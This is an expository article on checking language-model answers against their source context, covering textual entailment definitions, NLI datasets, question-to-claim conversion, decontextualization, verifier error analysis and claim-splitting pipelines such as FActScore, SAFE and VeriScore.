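# Checking a language model's answer against its context: entailment prompts and few-shot verifiers

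## What it means for an answer to be supported by its context

Many systems use a language model to answer questions from a text, called the context, such as a company's help pages, a patient leaflet or the results of a web search. The answer should be based on the context, but the model often departs from it. It may add a date, conflate two facts or fill a gap with something it learned in training. A verifier is a model that takes the context and a claim, which is a declarative statement drawn from the answer, and decides whether the context supports the claim.

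Suppose a model is given this context about an invented clinic: "The Marlow clinic opened in 2009. It stopped admitting overnight patients in 2021. Day patients are still seen from Monday to Friday." Someone asks, "When can day patients visit?", and the model answers, "Day patients have been seen on weekdays since 2021." The last sentence of the context supports "on weekdays", but nothing supports "since 2021", which is the year overnight admissions ended. A hurried reader would probably miss the error because the answer is fluent, on topic and half right.

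### Entailment, neutral and contradiction

A verifier tests for entailment. Computational linguists have used the word in a practical sense since 2005, when PASCAL, a European research network, ran the Recognising Textual Entailment challenge. Its organisers, Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini, defined the term in *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). A text T entails a hypothesis H if one can infer the meaning of H from the meaning of T, reading both as people typically would. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* later says that T entails H if "typically, a human reading T would infer that H ...". To check an answer, a verifier treats the context as T (the premise) and the claim as H.

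The organisers told annotators that the text must entail the whole hypothesis, so a single unsupported part is enough for a verdict of False. By that rule the whole Marlow answer fails, including the part about weekdays. The organisers also accepted inferences that were very probable but not certain. One of their texts mentions a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. The annotators marked the pair True, although he could in theory have been badly wounded and died the next year.

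The 2005 challenge had only the labels True and False. Later datasets split False into neutral and contradiction. For *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), Bowman, Angeli and colleagues showed crowd workers the caption of a photo and asked them to write three new captions, one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction). For the Marlow context, "The clinic sees day patients on Wednesdays" is an entailment, "The clinic has forty staff" is neutral, and "The clinic admits patients overnight" is a contradiction.

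The line between neutral and contradiction can be unclear. Bowman and colleagues point out that "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat. The claim about the Marlow starting date is also ambiguous. The context doesn't say when the first day patients came, which makes the claim neutral, but the word "still" suggests that they were coming before 2021, so an annotator who relied on that word could call the claim a contradiction.

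The dispute hardly matters to someone checking an answer, since the date lacks support on either reading. Recent work on verifiers therefore tends to go back to two labels. Sanyal, Xiao and colleagues (2024) merged neutral and contradiction into "not support" in *Are Machines Better at Complex Reasoning?*. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) did the same in *Verifying the Verifiers*, with the labels "attributable" and "not attributable". The verdicts here are "supported" and "not supported". Merging the labels loses the distinction between a claim that the context contradicts and one that it leaves open, and a contradicted claim is the more serious problem.

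### Why logic alone will not do

Logicians have a stricter notion, in which P strictly implies Q when it is impossible for P to be true and Q false. *Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018) gives counterexamples to this and several other logical definitions of textual entailment. Strict implication would have been a convenient definition because programs can check proofs.

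Strict implication counts too many answers as supported by a text. A self-contradictory text strictly implies everything, so a leaflet that gave two opening years for the same clinic would imply that El Paso is the capital of Texas. A handful of axioms strictly implies theorems whose proofs run to a hundred steps, which no ordinary reader would draw from them. Strict implication also excludes inferences that every reader makes. "There are Algerians in Paris" does not strictly imply that there are Algerians in France, since Paris could have belonged to another country. And a competent reader infers from "most of the passengers survived" that some died, although the sentence would still be true if all of them had survived.

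If the context says the clinic sees day patients from Monday to Friday, the answer "The clinic sees day patients from Monday to Thursday" strictly follows. But a patient who got that answer would conclude that the clinic doesn't see day patients on Fridays, so a careful reader should reject it. Korman and colleagues cite similar guidelines from the fifth entailment challenge, under which a text reporting that 30 people died in a train accident does not entail that 27 people died.

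They propose that T entails H if a typical reader of T would be justified in inferring H from it. They say "justified" because readers do not draw every inference they could. They also drop the phrase "most likely" because of cases like a raffle with a million tickets. If John has entered, he almost certainly lost, but the sentence reporting his entry does not establish who won. This seems to conflict with the 2005 rule that very probable inferences count. A reasonable way to reconcile the two is to ask where the probability comes from. In the cardinal's case, the text itself points to a death in 1993, whereas the odds against John come from arithmetic about raffles in general. The narrower reading is safer for a verifier because it excludes claims like "The Marlow clinic employs nurses", which is very likely true but has no support in the context.

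Entailment is also hard to check in practice because it depends on what the reader knows and can change when text is added. A chemist can infer from "ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green" that FeSO4·7H2O is green, but most people cannot. If the Marlow context also said "Friday sessions end this week", it would no longer support the claim that day patients can come on Fridays. A verifier that sees only a cropped passage may therefore accept a claim that the full document would rule out.

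### Truth, reference answers and support

People who evaluate question answering often confuse three questions: whether an answer is true, whether it matches the reference answer (the one marked correct in the test set), and whether the context supports it.

*Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?* (Chen, Choi and Durrett, 2021) turns questions and answers into claims and tests them with an entailment model. In one example, the question is who plays the bad guy in the television series *The Good Place*, and the answer is Ted Danson. This is correct, and a scorer with the reference answer would give it full marks, but the passage doesn't support it. According to the passage, Danson plays Michael, who introduces the heroine to a heaven-like utopia, and nothing in it makes Michael the villain. The entailment model rightly rejected the claim.

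A context can also support a false answer. Suppose the Marlow leaflet is out of date because the clinic dropped its Friday sessions last month. The leaflet still fully supports the answer "The clinic sees day patients from Monday to Friday", but that answer is now false. Whether it matches the reference answer depends on when someone wrote the reference.

A verifier can judge whether a context supports an answer without knowing whether either is true, because inferring something is different from believing it. In an example from Korman and colleagues, anyone may infer from "the moon is made of green cheese" that the moon is made of cheese, without believing either statement. The verifier compares the answer with its context and doesn't need to check the facts elsewhere.

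In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a criterion called "attributable to identified sources". A claim *s* meets it if an ordinary hearer would affirm the sentence "According to *P*, *s*", where *P* is the source. "According to the leaflet, the clinic sees day patients from Monday to Friday" passes, even if the leaflet is wrong, but "According to the leaflet, it has seen them on weekdays since 2021" fails. The claim must also make sense on its own; "he was 25 years old" cannot be judged without knowing who he was and at what date. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately do not judge whether the claim is true, and they leave the quality of the source to a separate measure. A verdict of "supported" is therefore a reason to believe the claim only as far as the source deserves trust.

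A verifier doesn't need to know whether a claim is true, but it does need some background knowledge. To accept "on weekdays", for example, it must know which days are weekdays. Competent people disagree about how much more knowledge it may use. Seo and colleagues examined 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and classed 159 as ambiguous. In about a fifth of those, the verdict depended on knowledge that the document did not supply, such as the fact that "Red Devils" in the claim and "United" in the article both mean Manchester United. Incomplete or indirect information in the document was a more common cause of ambiguity, at 38%.

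### From ranking answers to prompting a model

Question answering was part of the entailment project from the start. For one portion of the 2005 data, annotators took a question such as "Who is Ariel Sharon?" and a candidate answer, combined them into the statement "Ariel Sharon is Israel's Prime Minister", and asked whether a news sentence entailed it. Across the whole challenge, most systems' accuracies were between 50 and 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

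Even weak entailment systems were useful. Harabagiu and Hickl (2006), in *Methods for Using Textual Entailment in Open-Domain Question Answering*, added one to an existing question-answering system. On questions where the system could tell what type of answer to look for, re-ranking the retrieved passages by entailment raised accuracy from 32% to 52%. Unlike a modern verifier, their system tested for entailment between the question itself and a passage or candidate answer, without forming a claim.

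CLEF, a European evaluation campaign for multilingual search, introduced the Answer Validation Exercise in 2006. According to the *Overview of the CLEF 2006 Multilingual Question Answering Track*, a system combined the question and answer into a statement, and if the accompanying text entailed that statement, the answer was "expected to be correct". This treats a supported answer as a true one, which is safe only if the texts are reliable. The instructions on *Answer Validation Exercise*, a web page from UNED, the Spanish university that organised the exercise, are closer to checking an answer against its context. Participants had to reject an answer if it was wrong or if the text held too little evidence for it.

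These efforts lacked training data. The 2015 caption dataset, SNLI, supplied 570,152 labelled pairs. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, followed with MNLI, 433,000 pairs from ten genres that include telephone calls, government reports and fiction. They wanted the variety because photo captions rarely involve time, belief or obligation. Data on this scale let researchers build trained entailment models, which are usually small models fine-tuned on labelled pairs of premise and hypothesis. However, the premises average only 14 words in SNLI and 22 in MNLI, while the contexts behind real answers can run to pages.

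A general-purpose language model can check a claim against its context without such training, using only a prompt. In zero-shot prompting, the prompt contains instructions, the context and the claim. Sanyal and colleagues used little more than a premise, a hypothesis and the question "Given the premise, is the hypothesis correct?" In few-shot prompting, the prompt also includes some solved examples. One example might pair the context "The library closes at six" with the claim "The library closes at six on Sundays too" and the verdict "not supported", to show the model how strict to be. Seo and colleagues wrote nine such examples by hand. The examples don't change the model's weights, so they affect only the run in which they appear.

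A judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare outputs by any criterion, so a verifier that works from a prompt is one kind of judge. Seo and colleagues used verifiers and other judges in one pipeline. Four models acted as verifiers and gave verdicts with reasons. When a verdict differed from the human label, three other judges graded the reasoning, one for completeness, one for logical coherence and one for faithfulness. Their grades were not verdicts on whether a document supported a claim.

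### Two kinds of error and how to count them

A verifier that passes the Marlow starting date commits a false acceptance: it lets through a claim that the context does not support. One that rejects "The clinic sees day patients on Wednesdays", perhaps because the word "Wednesday" occurs nowhere in the context, commits a false rejection. Suppose careful readers have labelled 100 claims and a verifier then goes through them with this result:

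| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context supports the claim | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Context does not support it | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, is 86%. That sounds respectable for a verifier that let through half of the unsupported claims.

Precision and recall show the weakness when they are calculated separately for each label. Precision is the share of the verifier's uses of a label that are correct, and recall is the share of the claims deserving that label that receive it. For "supported", precision is 76/86, or 0.88, and recall is 76/80, or 0.95. For "not supported", they are 10/14 (0.71) and 10/20 (0.50). The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), which is 0.92 for "supported" and 0.59 for "not supported". Macro F1 is the plain average of these two scores, 0.75. Because it weights both labels equally,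 a verifier cannot score well by favouring the common one. A verifier that accepted all 100 claims would have an accuracy of 80% but a macro F1 of only 0.44.

"Supported" can be the rarer label. In SPARTE, a Spanish collection that UNED built from the output of real question-answering systems, the text entailed the hypothesis in only 24% of 2,804 pairs. A system that rejected every pair would be 76% accurate, so the organisers proposed scoring systems on how well they found the entailed pairs.

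Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. The formula is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). In the 2005 challenge, a second annotator agreed with the first on about 80% of pairs. True and False were equally common, so chance agreement was 50% and kappa was (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The verifier in the table agrees with the human readers on 86% of claims, but two raters who used "supported" as often as these do would agree on 71.6% by chance, so kappa is 0.51. Kappa is zero for the verifier that accepts everything.

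Disagreement among human annotators also limits how much a score can mean. Bowman and colleagues collected five labels per pair for a tenth of their data, and all five matched in 58% of cases. Kappa (in a version for more than two raters) was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. Annotators agreed least about statements that the premise leaves open, and an answer that goes slightly beyond its context is a statement of this kind. Merging neutral with contradiction doesn't make it easier to separate neutral from entailment. The PASCAL organisers deleted doubtful pairs, about a third of all the examples their annotators had written, but a verifier in use has to judge such cases too.

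## Turning a question and answer into a claim that can be tested

People and models often answer a question with a fragment. For example, a model asked when day patients can visit the Marlow clinic may reply "Monday to Friday", which is neither true nor false without the question. An entailment test needs a complete statement, so a pipeline that uses one has to turn the question, answer and context into a premise and a claim.

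In the Marlow case, the question "When can day patients visit?" and the answer "Monday to Friday" combine easily into the claim "Day patients can visit from Monday to Friday". The premise can be the whole context or only the sentence that contains the answer, "Day patients are still seen from Monday to Friday". That sentence doesn't name the clinic, so a pipeline may add "at the Marlow clinic" to make it stand alone. The claim doesn't name the clinic either, because the question didn't.

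### Rewriting the question and answer as a statement

Demszky, Guu and Liang (2018), in *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets*, studied the rewriting step in detail in order to turn question-answering datasets into training data for entailment models. For example, the question "Who called Taylor?" and the answer "Liz" become the statement "Liz called Taylor". If Liz is the right answer, the passage and that statement form an entailment pair.

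Their first converter relied on grammatical rules. It parsed the question, found the question word and the verb it belongs to, changed the word order to that of a statement and inserted the answer. Given "Where does Jim go to buy groceries?" and "Trader Joe's", it had to link "where" to "go", not "buy", and then choose a preposition. Native speakers make such choices without thinking, but the rules are hard to write down. For example, "the" is needed in "Sam works at the UN" but not in "Sam works at WHO". *Improving Retrieval-Based Question Answering with Deep Inference Models* (2018) describes another rule-based system from the same year, which sorted questions into 36 types with about four rules for each.

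Demszky and colleagues collected about 100,000 conversions of question-answer pairs into statements from crowd workers and trained a neural network on them. The workers saw the question and the answer but not the passage, so they could not add facts from it. The same precaution makes sense in a verifier, since a converter that has access to the context might correct a wrong answer before the verifier tests it.

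The network's output matched a human version word for word in 44 to 57% of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 30 to 54% for the rules. These figures understate the quality of the conversions, because most statements have several acceptable wordings. Human raters scored the human-written statements 4.8 out of 5 for completeness, and both systems' statements were within 0.3 points of that. Many of the remaining errors would not affect a verifier's result, such as the rules' "Madonna was born in August 16, 1958", which is clumsy but clear. Errors that change the meaning are worse, because the verifier then tests the wrong claim. For example, when the network converted a question about when Johnson crashed into the wall, it wrote that he "shot into the wall", which is a different event.

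The correct label for a well-formed claim can also differ from the one its answer suggests. Demszky and colleagues had crowd workers rate 2,000 statements about film plots, half of them made from wrong answers. The workers rated over 90% of the statements from right answers as more likely true than false, but they also rated about a fifth of those from wrong answers as likely. An unanswerable question doesn't always give a neutral claim either. If the text says only "The score was negative", nobody can answer "What was the exact score?", but a claim made from the answer "10" contradicts the text.

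Today a short prompt can do the conversion. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026), the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b is prompted to write one statement for each option of a multiple-choice question, keeping as much of the original wording as possible. The prompt in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (2026) is little more than "Convert the following question into a declarative sentence". It takes a yes/no question without an answer, so the statement corresponds to "yes". A verifier that used this prompt would have to negate the statement whenever the answer was "no".

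### Choosing the premise

Chen and colleagues preferred to use a single sentence as the premise, although the full context is the obvious choice because the answer should rest on it. Entailment models had been trained on short premises, and longer texts require other skills, such as working out who a pronoun refers to when the person was named several sentences earlier. A short premise also makes the verdict easier for a person to check. With the full context, they point out, someone might have to read an entire Wikipedia article to judge one claim.

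However, a sentence may lose its meaning out of context, so they rewrote it to stand alone, a step known as decontextualization. A model reads the sentence with its context, completes names, and replaces pronouns and phrases like "the series" with what they refer to, while trying to keep the meaning unchanged.

Decontextualization can fail in two ways. First, the rewriting model may miss a necessary change. In one example, the answer sentence attributed "the work" to Sun Tzu, and the model failed to replace "the work" with *The Art of War*. The verifier then rejected the claim that Sun Tzu was the author of *The Art of War*, even though the context supported it. Second, the missing fact may be in another sentence. A passage about the pop duo Roxette introduces them in its first sentence and lists "It Must Have Been Love" among their hits only later. A premise needs both sentences to support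 the claim that Roxette sang the song, but decontextualization as Chen and colleagues used it does not bring in later information.

### The experiment of Chen, Choi and Durrett

Chen and colleagues combined these steps to test whether entailment could verify a question-answering model's answers. The model was trained on Natural Questions, a collection of real users' questions, and answered by copying a span of text from the passage. To convert questions and answers into claims, they fine-tuned T5-3B, a text-to-text model with three billion parameters, on 86,000 of the conversions that Demszky and colleagues gathered. They fine-tuned a second T5-3B on 11,000 examples of decontextualized sentences. An entailment model based on RoBERTa, a smaller language model, then compared the outputs of the two T5 models.

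T5, the stronger converter, handled questions that the rules got wrong. One user asked which vice president of India was the first to later become president, but typed the question as an unfinished statement ending in "was?" The rules replaced "who" with the answer and left the rest unchanged, whereas T5 correctly put the answer at the end.

In the earlier example of *The Good Place*, the converter produced the claim "Ted Danson plays the bad guy in The Good Place". The second model expanded "The series", at the start of the answer sentence, to "The series The Good Place". That placed Danson in the right programme, so the claim failed only because the premise didn't identify his character as the bad guy. A viewer of the show would probably have supplied that fact without noticing, and a language model trained on text about the show might do the same.

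The first test applied an entailment model trained only on MNLI, the ten-genre dataset described earlier, to SQuAD 2.0, which mixes ordinary questions with ones that the passage cannot answer. The model rejected 78.5% of the answers that the question-answering model proposed for the unanswerable questions and accepted 82.5% of the reference answers to the answerable ones. One unanswerable question was which naval base fell to the Normans. In the passage, the base of Dyrrachium fell to the Byzantines, and the model rejected "Dyrrachium" because the premise didn't mention Normans. This is a good result for a model that had never seen SQuAD 2.0, though it was still wrong on about a fifth of each group. The test also leaves out wrong answers to questions that the passage does answer, which are common.

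The second test was about confidence. Suppose a system may decline to answer and responds only to the 20% of questions it is surest about. If its confidence is well placed, those answers should be unusually good. Chen and colleagues ranked answers from five datasets by confidence and scored them by F1, which in question answering usually measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer. Ranked by the question-answering model's own confidence, the top 20% scored 81.6. The score rose to 87.1 when the ranking combined that confidence with the entailment model's probability of "entailment":

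confidence = logistic(*w*₁ · *p*(answer) + *w*₂ · *p*(entailment))

The two weights were set using only 100 held-out examples. The entailment model in this combination was trained on MNLI and on 191,000 pairs made by running Natural Questions through the conversion pipeline.

Entailment models trained only on entailment or fact-checking data ranked answers poorly, and Chen and colleagues concluded that such models "cannot be used by themselves as effective verifiers" for question answering. Adding the Natural Questions pairs to the training data raised the entailment model only to about the level of the question-answering model. The gain to 87.1 came from combining two signals that are wrong on different questions.

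The scoring probably accounts for some of this weakness. F1 rewards agreement with the reference answer, so a verifier loses points when it correctly rejects "Ted Danson" for lack of evidence. The new training pairs have a related flaw. Chen and colleagues labelled a pair as entailed whenever the predicted answer was correct, so an example like *The Good Place* would have entered the training data as an entailment. A model trained on such labels presumably learns to accept some answers that lack full evidence.

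They also tested whether the two rewriting steps helped, again with the model trained on MNLI. They replaced the converted claim with the question and answer joined together, and the decontextualized sentence with either the original sentence or the full context. Both steps improved the results, but on Natural Questions and on BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, the full context did better than the decontextualized sentence, presumably because of cases like Roxette's. These results support conversion when the verifier is a small model trained on pairs of short statements. The support is weaker for a large language model, which has seen plenty of questions and long documents in training.

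### When the verifier's errors are not errors

Chen and colleagues then read 300 cases, 100 from each of three datasets, in which their verifier disagreed with the reference answers, and sorted them by cause. TriviaQA, one of the three datasets, pairs trivia questions with web and Wikipedia text.

| Cause of the disagreement | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty conversion of the question | 3 | 2 | 2 |
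| Faulty decontextualization | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Mistake by the entailment model | 51 | 16 | 68 |
| Right answer, but the context doesn't support it | 23 | 42 | 2 |
| Support lies elsewhere in the context | 11 | 16 | 4 |
| Acceptable answer that differs from the reference | 3 | 13 | 7 |
| Wrong or incomplete reference answers | 5 | 11 | 10 |

The fourth row, which they call "wrong context", covers about a quarter of the cases from Natural Questions and two fifths of those from TriviaQA. One question asks who developed the central processing unit. The expected answer is John von Neumann, but the passage says only that he distributed a draft report on a computer called EDVAC. The verifier rejected the claim, which counts as a mistake when scored against the reference answer. Chen and colleagues argue that rejection is the better outcome. If the verifier's task is to decide whether the context supports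 the answer, they are clearly right, and the verdicts in these 67 cases are correct.

In another 49 cases, the last two rows, the verifier accepted a reasonable answer that the reference didn't allow for, such as "Branson, Missouri" where the reference had "Branson". In total, 116 of the 300 supposed errors should not count against a verifier that checks for support. The 31 cases like Roxette's are different because a user would still have received the wrong verdict. The entailment model judged its premise correctly, but the pipeline had removed the evidence.

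The choice of dataset makes a large difference because the passages were obtained in different ways. In Natural Questions and TriviaQA, the passage came from a search and might not cover everything in the question. SQuAD 2.0's annotators had the passage in front of them, and only two of the dataset's cases were of the "wrong context" kind. Systems that answer from search results are closer to the first two datasets, so scoring their verifier against reference answers will probably make it look worse than it is.

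The entailment model itself made 135 mistakes, 109 of them false rejections. Some are debatable. According to one passage, Henry Flagler built a railroad in Florida and "towns grew and farmland was cultivated along the rail line". The model rejected the claim that these were results of the railroad. Chen and colleagues count this as an error, but a strict reader could object that the passage doesn't explicitly state a causal link. One of the false acceptances is a clearer error. A user had asked who "darrell brother" was in *The Walking Dead*, apparently meaning the character Daryl. The answering model replied "Daryl", and the entailment model accepted the claim that Daryl was Daryl's brother.

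### How the conversion goes wrong

Faulty conversions caused only seven of the 300 disagreements, but they matter because five of the seven were false acceptances. A faulty conversion may produce a claim that is true and easy to support. All eleven decontextualization faults led to false rejections, because a premise that has lost a detail supports less than it should.

This happens when the answer is of the wrong type. When asked "How old is the vice president of the United States?", the question-answering model answered "Mike Pence". The converter turned the question and answer into "Mike Pence is the vice president of the United States". A passage about Pence would support that sentence, so the verifier would accept the answer even though it doesn't give his age.

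Long questions cause a different failure. One question began by stating that Theodore Roosevelt had formed the Progressive Party after losing the Republican nomination, then asked what else people called the party. The converter copied the opening statement and left out the answer, so the verifier would have tested the same claim whatever the model had answered. A simple program could catch this by checking that the claim contains the answer. It would miss the Pence case, where the answer is present but doesn't fit the question.

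A false presupposition, something the question wrongly takes for granted, is harder to deal with. Suppose someone asks, "Why did the Marlow clinic close in 2021?", and the model answers, "Because it stopped admitting overnight patients." The context supports the answer on its own. Conversion gives "The Marlow clinic closed in 2021 because it stopped admitting overnight patients", which a verifier should reject, since the clinic still sees day patients. Conversion helps here by putting the assumption into the claim, where the verifier can test it. But the verdict doesn't show whether the question or the answer is at fault. And if the model had replied "It didn't close", a converter that only slots answers into questions would have produced nonsense.

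Chen and colleagues suggest adding a separate check for presuppositions. One way to do this is with the two prompts in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026). The first lists everything a question takes for granted, and the second labels each item true or false. The second prompt has no place for a context, so a verifier that checks for support in the context would have to add one. According to the paper's subtitle, however, "weak presupposition verification degrades general QA performance".

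### Keeping the question in the prompt

A language model can read a question, so a pipeline may not need to convert the question and answer into a claim. *Benchmarking Query-Conditioned Natural Language Inference* (Canby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a version of entailment in which the model receives a premise, a hypothesis and a query, and decides how the premise and hypothesis relate with respect to the query. "Jack is working in the park" contradicts "Jack is sleeping in the park" in an ordinary entailment test. If the query is "Where is Jack?", the label becomes entailment, because he is in the park in both sentences.

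They used GPT-4o to help turn four existing datasets into 21,655 examples of this kind. The one closest to checking an answer comes from RAGTruth, in which language models answered questions from retrieved passages and people marked the unsupported parts. FactScore compares biographies written by language models with Wikipedia. Of the other two, one pairs image descriptions based on the SNLI captions, and RobustQA pairs documents that answer "yes" or "no" to the same question. The table gives the average balanced accuracy of five models from the GPT and Gemini families. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracies on the two labels, so guessing scores about 50%.

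| Dataset | Zero-shot, with query | Few-shot, with query | Zero-shot, no query | Few-shot, no query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 64.7% | 69.2% | 56.5% | 54.6% |
| RobustQA | 61.0% | 64.8% | 58.9% | 57.8% |
| RAGTruth | 65.3% | 72.6% | 61.3% | 67.8% |
| FactScore | 79.5% | 79.8% | 66.6% | 59.5% |

Including the query helped everywhere, but the biggest gains came largely from how the data was designed. In FactScore, the same two biographies come with 28 queries on average. An invented date of birth makes the label "not entailed" for the query about that date, but the label for the query about the person's profession stays "entailed". A model that can't see the query can't tell these cases apart. Even using the correct labels to pick the most common one for each pair of texts would reach only 75%.

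Adding the query gained only four or five points on RAGTruth, and Canby and colleagues give a convincing reason. The hypothesis there is a full answer to the query, so it already contains most of what the query would add. The query therefore matters most when the answer is a fragment.

The scores are less informative, because the models, among them GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are old by late 2026 and the labels are imperfect. When Canby and colleagues checked small samples by hand, they agreed with between 76% and 94% of the labels, depending on the dataset. They also compared including the query in the prompt only with leaving it out, not with converting the question and answer into a claim. Chen and colleagues compared conversion with an unconverted question, but only for a small entailment model. Neither experiment shows which method is better for a large language model.

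Canby and colleagues also had a model answer the query once from each text and then judge entailment from the two answers alone. On RAGTruth this averaged 58.8%, well below ordinary few-shot prompting. One of their examples shows why. The premise says that the only girl in the class won the track meet and the spelling bee, and the hypothesis says that Charlotte, the only girl in the class, won the track meet. Asked who won the track meet, a model might answer "the girl who won the spelling bee" from the first text and "Charlotte" from the second. Both answers are correct, but without the texts nobody could tell that they refer to the same person.

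Putting the question in the prompt can narrow what the verifier checks. In the RAGTruth examples, an answer is labeled "entailment" as long as the parts relevant to the query have support, even if another part does not. For example, someone who asks when day patients can visit might get the earlier answer, "Day patients have been seen on weekdays since 2021", in which the starting date is invented. A verifier following the RAGTruth rule could accept this answer because the person only asked about the days. A stricter rule that requires support for every part of a claim would reject it. Someone who checks answers usually wants the verifier to use the question to complete a fragment, but still check the whole answer.

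### What recent pipelines do

Several recent prompts leave the question and answer unchanged. *Multimodal QUD* (2026), which deals with questions about scientific figures, gives GPT-5-mini the figure's caption, the source text, the question and the answer. The prompt requires every claim in the answer to be traceable to the caption or the text, which guards against the narrowing just described. It also rules out non-answers such as "can be identified by looking at the figure", which assert so little that they could easily pass an entailment test.

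*GRACE* (2026) applies a similar test to the questions themselves, using a prompt to check whether each question's correct answer follows solely from the passage. The prompt excludes questions that call for something new, such as an unstated assumption or a fact that would weaken an argument. The passage can't support the correct answers to these questions, so it is sensible to remove them before testing a verifier.

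Candussio (2026), in *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness*, reviews the conversion method of Chen and colleagues but does not use it. Instead, a model picks an answer from a list of options, comments on whether the choice is right, and then makes a final decision, with the question, options and context in the prompt each time. On 352 questions from HotpotQA, each with two options and the relevant passages supplied, this raised Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 53.4% to 80.7%. The initial accuracy was little better than chance, perhaps partly because the model had to name an option without first reasoning. Averaged over three sets of questions, the comment added 26.7 points and the final decision 1.1. Candussio reports that the pipeline also beat ordinary step-by-step prompting. However, these scores measure only whether the model picked the right option, which it can do without support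 from the passage.

Pipelines for longer answers still use conversion, usually breaking an answer into several claims and testing each one. Because a claim loses its surroundings when it is taken out of an answer, newer pipelines decontextualize it, as Chen and colleagues did with premise sentences taken from a context. *JointCQ* (2025) gives a model a question and its answer, and prompts it to write claims that make sense alone and contain no unclear pronouns. A verifier then compares each claim with text found by a search, and labels the claim correct or a hallucination, or the text irrelevant. The "irrelevant" label would suit some of the "wrong context" cases.

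The question is especially useful for lists. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives the example of someone who asks how companies can improve their sustainability practices and receives a set of bullet points. "Sourcing materials from sustainable suppliers" is a fragment, but combined with the question it becomes the claim that companies can improve their sustainability practices by sourcing materials that way. "Some examples include:" doesn't become a claim even with the question, and the prompt instructs the model to say so.

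Some sentences remain unclear even when read with the question. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) allows a model to replace a pronoun or a partial name only if the full form appears in the question or the context. If several readings are still reasonable, the model must output "Cannot be decontextualized". This is safer than guessing, because a wrong guess would make the verifier check a claim that the answer didn't make. But it leaves part of the answer untested, and a pipeline that drops such parts without reporting them will make the answer look better supported than it is.

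## Splitting long answers into claims and combining the verdicts

A long answer usually mixes supported and unsupported statements, so a single verdict doesn't show how much of it is supported. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had people check biographies written by ChatGPT against Wikipedia. The average sentence contained 4.4 separate facts, and about 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. In one of their examples, two thirds of the facts in one text are supported and only a tenth of the facts in another, but a rule that requires every fact to be supported gives both texts a score of zero. A "partly supported" label would be vague, and Min and colleagues warn that annotators may disagree about what it means.

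A single test of the whole text can also miss an error. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) gave an entailment model a document and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence had no support in the document. The model assigned entailment a probability of 0.91. When they tested each summary sentence separately against each document sentence, the unsupported one never scored above 0.04.

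### From an answer to a list of claims

Suppose the model in the Marlow example gives a longer reply: "The Marlow clinic opened in 2009. Day patients have been seen on weekdays since 2021. It no longer admits anyone overnight, which is a pity." A typical pipeline extracts the claims, rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, and drops whatever nobody could verify. It then finds relevant passages for each claim, judges the claim against them and combines the verdicts. Here that gives four claims:

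| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The Marlow clinic opened in 2009 | supported |
| The Marlow clinic sees day patients on weekdays | supported |
| The Marlow clinic began seeing day patients in 2021 | not supported |
| The Marlow clinic no longer admits patients overnight | supported |

The splitter replaced "it" with the clinic's name and left out the opinion "which is a pity". In the second sentence, "since 2021" could mean that day care began in 2021 or only that the weekday timetable did. The splitter used the first reading in the third claim. The Marlow context supports neither reading, but another context might support only one of them.

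### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Three procedures from 2023 and 2024 shaped this kind of checking. In FActScore, a language model breaks each sentence into short statements that each contain one piece of information. The system then retrieves passages from Wikipedia and asks a model whether each statement is true or false. The statements keep their pronouns, so one may read "His notable film credits include The Game". This does little harm in a biography, because the system already has the name of the person whose article it needs to search.

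SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) searches Google instead. A pronoun such as "his" is useless in a search query, so SAFE has a model revise each claim to remove vague references and then judge whether the claim is relevant to the question. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found problems with both the splitting and the relevance check. SAFE split a remark about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, ranging from "Longwood House is a place" to the claim that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world. On five test texts, the relevance check removed 11% of 211 claims, but more than half of those were relevant.

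VeriScore extracts only claims that describe a single event or state, with details such as time and place. It ignores opinions, advice and fiction. The prompt includes the question, up to three sentences before the one being split, and one sentence after it, so the model can resolve pronouns while it extracts claims. In the VeriScore paper's own comparison, annotators preferred its claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgements. The instructions favoured VeriScore somewhat, since they asked for the list with the least unverifiable content and SAFE ran without its relevance check. But the instructions alone can't easily explain such a wide margin.

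VeriScore's claims are larger than FActScore's. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" is one claim in VeriScore, and it fails if any part lacks support. When people checked 320 VeriScore claims against search results, they found support for 55% and a contradiction for under 3%. The rest were inconclusive, usually because the results didn't mention some part of the claim or the link between its parts.

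### The share of supported claims

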